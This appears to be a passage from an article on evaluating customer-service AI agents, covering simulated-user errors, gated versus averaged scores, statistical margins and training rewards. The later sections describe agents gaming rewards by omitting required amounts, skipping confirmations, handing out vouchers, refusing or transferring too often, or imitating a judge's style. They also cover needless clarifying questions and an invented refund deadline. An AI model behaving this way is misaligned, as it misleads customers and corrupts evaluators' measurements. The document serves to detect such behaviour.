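| Barres and colleagues, airline | 100, failed or not | User erred in 47%, critically in 13% |
| Barres and colleagues, retail | 50, failed or not | User erred in 40%, critically in 12% |
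| Barres and colleagues, telecom | 50, failed or not | User erred in 16%, critically in 6% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, retail | 45 failed ones | User caused 40% of failures |

Yao and colleagues examined who was to blame when a conversation failed. Barres and colleagues had two annotators check every message from the simulated user, including those in successful conversations, and counted an error as critical only if it made the task impossible to complete. Most retail errors broke the conversation's format without harming the outcome. In the critical ones, the user mainly left out a required condition or ended the conversation too early. In all eight telecom errors, the user ended the conversation early by signalling a transfer to a human before the agent had made it.

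The rate of critical user errors is much higher as a share of failures than as a share of all conversations. The gpt-4.1 agent failed about 26% of retail tasks. If the 12% of conversations with a critical user error all failed, they made up about 46% (12/26) of the failures, which is close to the 40% that Seshadri and colleagues found.

On the airline tasks, gpt-4.1 failed about 44% of the time, so by the same conversion, critical user errors would have been present in about 13/44, or 30%, of failures, still well above the original 4%. The remaining difference may come from the change of user model, the revised tasks, or the way annotators assigned blame when both sides made mistakes. Whatever the cause, the 4% figure doesn't justify skipping an audit.

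Newer simulators make fewer critical errors. In the banking domain, with GPT-5.2 as the customer, Sierra found them in only 4 of 194 conversations. But an error counts as critical only if it affects whether the task is scored as a success. Jain and Sandhu tested the same domain with other user models and found at least one violation of some kind in 11% to 25% of conversations. A simulated customer who volunteers an account number may do no harm to a measure of task success but can seriously distort a count of the agent's questions.

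### Which measures suffer most

The measures most at risk are those that depend on what the customer says and when.

| Measure | User behaviour that distorts it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked and customer effort | Volunteers details | The agent seems to need few questions |
| Conversation length and area under the progress curve | Volunteers details | The agent seems faster |
| Handling of corrections | Accepts the agent's mistakes | Recovery goes untested |
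| Confirmation before a change | Agrees and ends the conversation in one message | The agent can't act on the confirmation |
| Truth of claims about the customer's phone | Reports an action it never took | The agent repeats a false report |
| Tone | Is unusually polite | The agent becomes more polite too |

Conversations with simulated customers were more polite than those with human customers in Seshadri's data. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for human customers. The agent used them in 52.0% of its messages to simulated customers and 41.1% of its messages to human customers.

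Across Jain and Sandhu's seven user models, more faithful simulated customers had longer conversations. The correlation between fidelity and the average number of agent turns was 0.955, and the choice of user model changed that average by 26%. A shop that switches to a better simulator could easily mistake the longer conversations for a decline in its agent's performance.

Checks that compare a refund with the order, or a stated price with a tool result, are safer because the evidence doesn't come from the simulated customer, but they cover only the situations the customer creates.

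### Checking the customer before scoring the agent

The simplest safeguard is to check each user message before the agent sees it. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, revising the simulated user's messages raised the share of fully faithful dialogues from 82.5% to 97.5%.

Bogavelli and colleagues check each conversation after it ends and rerun it if the simulated customer made a serious error. An LLM judge looks for five faults: extra requests, early endings, missing information, repeated requests, and choices that contradict the customer's instructions. Across four phone agents, they reran 12.0% of attempts. Early endings were the most common fault, occurring in 63.9% of the conversations flagged for the customer's behaviour. The judge does not check whether the customer gives information before the agent asks for it, so the check protects the success flag but not a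 count of the agent's questions.

For a shop, the audit could go like this:

1. For each task, write down what the customer may volunteer, what must wait for a question, which mistakes the customer should object to, and when the conversation may end.
2. Use code to find details that appear before the agent asks for them, and endings in the same message as a "yes". Give the remaining criteria to an LLM judge, which needs the same validation as a judge of the agent.
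3. Label each fault with the measures it affects. Mei's early order number rules out the question counts but not the check on her refund.
4. Rerun conversations whose outcome the customer spoiled, and report the number of reruns for each agent.

Zheng and colleagues suggest comparing agents only on conversations in which the customer made no mistakes. This can favour an agent that provokes mistakes. Suppose two equally good agents would each pass 90% of 80 short tasks and 30% of 20 long ones, or 78% overall. The second agent sends more messages, and the simulated customer mistakenly ends half of its long conversations early. If the evaluator discards those ten conversations, the second agent has 72 successes on short tasks and about three on long ones, which is 75 out of 90, or 83%. It seems 5 points better than the first agent because fewer of its long tasks were counted.

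Rerunning the ten conversations keeps the mix of tasks the same. If rerunning fails, the evaluator can remove the same tasks for both agents. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes such a filter, which identifies faulty items once, from a baseline's runs, and removes them for every method. Filtering each method's runs separately would have excluded more failures for some methods than for others.

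An audit can catch a simulated customer departing from its instructions, but one that follows them perfectly can still behave unlike any real customer. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test with two or three user models from different families and report the range of scores. Chong and colleagues varied the personas' expertise, but personas should differ in other ways too. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulates customers who ask for services that don't exist, wander off the subject or lose patience, but still pursue their original goal. Such customers give evaluators more chances to see how an agent recovers.

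A small sample of conversations with people can show which simulated results to trust. With 50 conversations and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the sample can't confirm a precise success rate. It is more useful for checking behaviour, such as how often people give their order number unasked or object to a wrong statement. The participants should include the groups of customers the shop serves, because a simulator that resembles one group may represent another poorly.

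## Combining the scores and reporting them

Mei's conversation now has more than a dozen scores, and they conflict. The success flag is 1, gated success is 0, and the five-aspect rubric from ToolTurns gives about 0.95. A shop choosing between two agents has to decide using scores like these. It can report them separately, combine them in a weighted average, or use a gate, which counts a conversation as a success only if it passes every required check.

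### Which qualities can make up for others

Separate scores keep all the information but don't rank the agents. If one agent is more polite and the other sends fewer refunds to the wrong card, someone still has to decide which matters more.

A weighted average sets in advance how far high scores on some qualities can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a shop gives equal weight to five qualities, each scored from 0 to 1. An agent that pays an unauthorised refund scores 0 for policy, but if it scores 1 for politeness, clarity, speed and accuracy, its average is 0.8. An agent that follows every rule and scores 0.75 on the other four qualities also averages 0.8, though few shops would consider the two equally good.

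Cao and colleagues criticise existing frameworks for letting measures offset each other in this way, and their own data show how an average can overstate performance. On the airline tasks, Mistral-Large-3 dealt with the customer's questions in 99% of conversations but complied with the policy in only 36%. Its average over the six checks in their gate is 0.64. Every agent scored 1.00 on three further checks, which covered tone, identity and the protection of personal data. Adding those three would raise Mistral's average to 0.76, while its gated success would stay at 0.09.

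A gate has the opposite fault, because it treats a slip and a serious breach alike. One compromise is to weight violations by severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and count only the worst violation in each conversation. Their safety score is

$$1-\Pr[\text{violation}]\times\text{average severity of violations}$$

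Four slight violations in 100 conversations give the same safety score (0.99) as one catastrophic violation, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average and treat it as a hard constraint. The score also depends on how the severity levels are defined. They instruct their judge to rate the exposure of personal data as "high" severity, at 6 to 8 points out of 10, but their formula counts anything above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium.

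To choose between the methods, a shop can ask whether any amount of one quality would make up for a lack of the other.

| Qualities | Would more of one make up for less of the other? | How to report them |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and authorised refunds | No | Gate on authorisation |
| Brevity and clarity | Yes, within reason | Average |
| Satisfaction and spending on vouchers | Yes, until the budget runs out | Limit on total spending |
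| Speed and warmth | People at the shop disagree | Separate scores |

Even where an average makes sense, the weights can be misleading. ToolTurns gives efficiency and consistency the same weight, but the nine agents' scores span a range of 0.26 for efficiency and only 0.09 for consistency. Gholami and colleagues point out that efficiency therefore accounts for more of the differences in agents' total scores than any other aspect. If efficiency and adaptability swapped weights, Claude Opus 4.8 would lead GPT-5.4-mini by 0.839 to 0.827 instead of narrowly trailing it.

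Any average is worth calculating with a second plausible set of weights to see whether the ranking changes. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a dialogue benchmark, reports its scores both with equal weights for all turns and with separate weights for the first two. In its main setting, the first two turns get 0.10 each and the other eight share the remaining 0.80, which is also 0.10 each. The two sets of weights are therefore identical for a ten-turn conversation, so comparing them can't show whether the ranking depends on the weights.

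### The arithmetic of a gate

Suppose an agent passes each of six checks 95% of the time. If the checks are independent, the share of conversations that pass all six is

$$0.95^6\approx 0.74$$

An agent that passes each of twelve independent checks 95% of the time would pass all twelve in 54% of conversations. With six independent checks, it would have to pass each one 99.1% of the time to pass all six in 95% of conversations. Adding a check can never raise a gated success rate, so these rates are comparable only between agents that faced the same checks.

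Checks are rarely independent in practice. In ToolTurns, the best agent resolved 69.6% of requests. If successes were independent, it would resolve all three requests in about 34% of conversations, but it did so in 39.8% because successes tended to occur in the same conversations. With six checks that each pass 95% of the time, the gated rate (the share of conversations that pass all six) can range from 70%, if no two failures occur in the same conversation, to 95%, if the six checks always fail together.

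The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it raises a false alarm 2% of the time on each of six checks, it will wrongly fail about 11% of flawless conversations ($1-0.98^6$). Evaluators should therefore compare both the individual checks and the gate's final verdict with human labels before correcting the measured rate for the judge's errors.

These figures are a reason to keep the number of checks in the gate small. A shop might check whether the final database is correct, whether the customer consented to changes, whether the agent accessed other customers' records, and whether it made false claims about money. It can count lesser faults, such as an incomplete explanation, separately.

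### How precise is a success rate of 60%?

Suppose an agent tries 50 tasks four times each and succeeds in 120 of the 200 runs. The margin of error depends on how similar the runs of the same task are. With $m$ tasks, $k$ runs per task, a success rate $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same task, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{mk}\,\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big)}$$

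If the runs are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the margin is about 7 points. If all four runs of a task always give the same result, $\rho$ is 1 and the repeats add no information, so the margin is about 14 points, the same as for 50 single runs. At $\rho=0.5$, the margin is 11 points.

An evaluator can calculate the standard error without knowing $\rho$ by taking the standard deviation of the 50 tasks' success rates and dividing it by $\sqrt{50}$. To make the average more precise, it is better to add new tasks than more runs, because 200 different tasks with one run each would give a margin of 7 points. Repeated runs are still necessary for pass^k.

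*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports the standard deviation of accuracy over several runs of the same 19 questions. This measures how stable an agent is on those questions, but not how much its score would vary on different ones. An agent that solves the same 12 questions every time has a standard deviation of 0, even though its score on 19 other questions of the same kind could easily differ by 20 percentage points.

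When two agents try the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task, because the same success rates can be stronger or weaker evidence of a difference depending on which tasks each agent passed. Suppose each tries 50 tasks once, and the first passes 30 and the second 36. If the second agent passed everything the first did and six more, two equally good agents would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. If instead 16 tasks were passed only by the second agent and 10 only by the first, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

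### Rare violations and chance findings

An agent that breaks no rule in 50 conversations may still have a violation rate of up to about 6%. When an evaluator finds no violations in $n$ independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the violation rate is roughly $3/n$, so it takes about 300 clean cases to show that the rate is below 1%. Only conversations in which the rule applied count as cases. If one conversation in five involves a refund, showing that the agent breaks a refund rule less than 1% of the time takes about 1,500 conversations.

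Comparing agents on rare violations takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one agent breaks a rule in 1% of cases and another in 2%, a shop would need about 2,300 cases from each. For serious breaches, writing tasks designed to provoke them is more practical, but the resulting rate applies to those tasks, not to conversations with ordinary customers.

Using more measures raises the risk of finding a difference by chance. If two equally good agents are compared on twelve independent measures, with a 5% risk of a false finding on each, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 46%. Measures of the same conversations overlap, so the real risk is usually lower, but splitting the results by customer group raises it again. The shop should choose the few measures it will base its decision on before it sees any results, and check other striking differences on new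 tasks. If all twelve have to count, a simple correction is to require a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, for each.

### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For outcome consistency, they run each of $T$ tasks several times and calculate the share of successes $\hat p_t$ for each task:

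$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1. A task it passes in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one it passes in three of five scores 0.04. Two agents with the same 60% success rate can have very different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task would score 0.04 over many runs. The first is much easier to deploy, because the shop can find out which tasks it fails and send those to a person.

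An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure can only be interpreted alongside the success rate. It is also too high on average with few runs. An agent that passes each task with probability one half should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2.

Other measures compare how the agent works from run to run. One compares how often it uses each type of action, and another uses edit distance to compare the order of its actions. A third measures how much cost, time and similar resources vary.

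The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that an earlier audit had found faulty. It also used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and files. Each agent tried every task five times.

Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. They handled tool failures well, but many still struggled when the instructions were reworded. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

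Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was. On τ-bench, most agents' stated confidence separated successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A shop therefore can't rely on an agent's stated confidence to choose which conversations a person should check.

With 26 tasks and five runs, the margin of error for a 60% success rate is between 8 and 19 points, so small differences between individual models mean little. The study also used only one agent program per benchmark, and newer models have since been released. The slow overall trend is better supported because it covers 15 models and two quite different tests.

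### When a measure becomes a training target

Developers also use scores to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Any gap between the score and what customers want then matters much more, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour customers don't want.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to work with users over several turns. The reward for a conversation was

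$$R=\text{task success}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)+\text{interactivity}$$

Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. An LLM judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. To score a reply, the program generates several continuations of the conversation with a simulated user, each a few turns long, and averages their rewards. A clarifying question can therefore score well if it leads to a better answer later.

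In simulated document editing, one trained version of a model scored 92 out of 100 for interactivity, compared with 62 for the original model when prompted to ask questions. The similarity of its documents to the target texts rose only from 35.0 to 36.8. The largest gain was in interactivity, the part of the reward that a judge scores. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an essay on this work, notes that such experience scores have no formal definition.

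A trial with 201 people provides much better evidence. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% over the original model and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Of its users, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. People graded their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether other readers would have liked them better. But the benefit seen with simulated users also appeared with real ones, who wrote in shorter fragments and changed direction more often.

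Training also led to more needless questions. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues gave a version trained on coding conversations a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions from another source. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% before training, but also on 27.7% of the unambiguous ones, up from 9.6%. One participant in the trial complained about having to repeat information.

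### Vouchers and missing amounts

A food-delivery company faces a similar problem, because an agent can often please an angry customer with a voucher. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, to satisfy simulated customers while giving vouchers in at most 30% of conversations. The penalty for a voucher rises during training when the agent exceeds this limit and falls when it stays below. An LLM judge also rewards the agent for following service principles in each turn. The table compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter model.

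| Training | Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for vouchers | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Adjusted penalty | 2.74 | 30.8% |
| Rewards for service principles only | 2.42 | 41.2% |

The adjusted penalty brought the voucher rate close to the limit, while the fixed one made the agent give fewer vouchers than the limit allowed. The agent trained only on service principles scored well for logic but left customers the least satisfied. The satisfaction gaps are less certain than the voucher rates, because the satisfaction score of 2.74 had a standard deviation of 0.10 over three tests.

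The satisfaction scores also come from simulated customers, whose ratings were the training reward. Results on τ²-bench, which was not part of the training, are therefore more convincing. There, the larger agent, with 14 billion parameters, passed 28% of airline tasks, compared with 20% for a version trained only on example conversations. The difference is four tasks out of 50, but both model sizes improved in all three domains.

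Leaving something out of the reward can also change how an agent behaves. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained agents on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, partly so that agents couldn't earn credit just for formatting tool calls well. But they dropped the check for required information in the agent's messages because it interfered with learning to use the tools. Under that reward, Mei's agent could return the bottle without mentioning either amount and still receive a reward of 1.

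During training, the agents made fewer calls to the calculator, a thinking tool and the tool that transfers customers to a person. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency. It could also mean that agents calculate less when they get no reward for telling the customer a total. Checking the amounts in their messages would help decide between these explanations.

Testing on the training tasks also made the improvement look larger. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 47.6% to 72.6% on the retail tasks used in training, but only from 24.8% to 28.3% in the telecom domain, which was not used in training.

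### How agents can game brevity and early progress

A reward for brevity would favour withholding information Mei had asked for over removing a false claim. In turn 4, her agent wrote 25 words. Omitting the saving from the exchange would cut ten of them, while omitting the false "within three days" would cut only three. A reward for early progress has a similar flaw, because the agent that returned the bottle before giving Mei the amounts had the largest area under the progress curve.

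A held-out check is one that the developers don't use for training, and it should measure the harm that the target might encourage.

| Training target | How an agent can game it | Held-out check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer words | Leaves out amounts, conditions or reasons | List what the customer asked for and mark what the agent ignored |
| Fewer customer messages | Guesses, or skips the confirmation | Count wrong guesses and unconfirmed changes |
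| Early progress | Acts before the customer has decided | Require the right order, and count changes the customer regrets |
| Few violations | Refuses or transfers too often | Include tasks where the agent should say yes |
| High satisfaction | Makes promises or gives vouchers | Check claims and spending, and survey customers again later |
| A high score from an LLM judge | Imitates the style that the judge prefers | Have people label a sample |

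The held-out tasks should also use a different simulated user, since an agent can learn the habits of the one it trained with. A check stops being held out once developers use it to choose between versions. If they try twenty prompts and keep the one with the fewest unconfirmed changes, that count will probably be lower than it would be on new tasks. They need a final set of tasks that they use only once, after choosing.

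### A score sheet for Mei's conversation

The sheet below puts the success flag next to the other scores. To pass its gate, a conversation needs a correct final database, no unauthorised changes, the user's consent and no unsupported claims about money. Whether the user consented is still disputed under the original confirmation rule, but the conversation fails the gate anyway because of the invented deadline.

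A report on a whole test set would also need the number of cases and a margin of error in each row, and a list of serious violations with links to the conversations.

| Measure | Result | Reason | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success flag | 1 | Correct database, and both amounts in the messages | Comparison with other tests |
| Final database | Correct | Right item and right card | Gate |
| Incorrect changes | 0 of 1 | The return was the only change | Gate |
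| Consent to the return | Disputed | Mei asked for it but never saw all the details together | Gate, once the rule is clear |
| Supported claims | 5 of 6 | No source for "within three days" | Gate for claims about money |
| **Gated success** | **0** | The invented deadline | Decision |
| Necessary tool calls | 5 of 5 | All lookups and the return | Separate score |
| Unnecessary tool calls | 1 | It read the order twice | Separate score |
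| Requests dealt with | 3 of 3 | Return made, exchange openly declined, amounts given | Separate score |
| Clarity of the choice | 3 of 4 | Mei had to ask for the amounts | Separate score |
| Tone | No fault | Short, neutral replies | Separate score |
| Progress after each exchange | 0.25, 0.75, 1 | Four subgoals in three exchanges | Diagnosis |
| Avoidable questions | Not scored | The simulated Mei gave her order number unasked | Needs a new run |
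| Handling of corrections | Not scored | Mei had nothing to correct | Needs another task |
| Consistency | Not scored | Only one attempt | Needs more runs |
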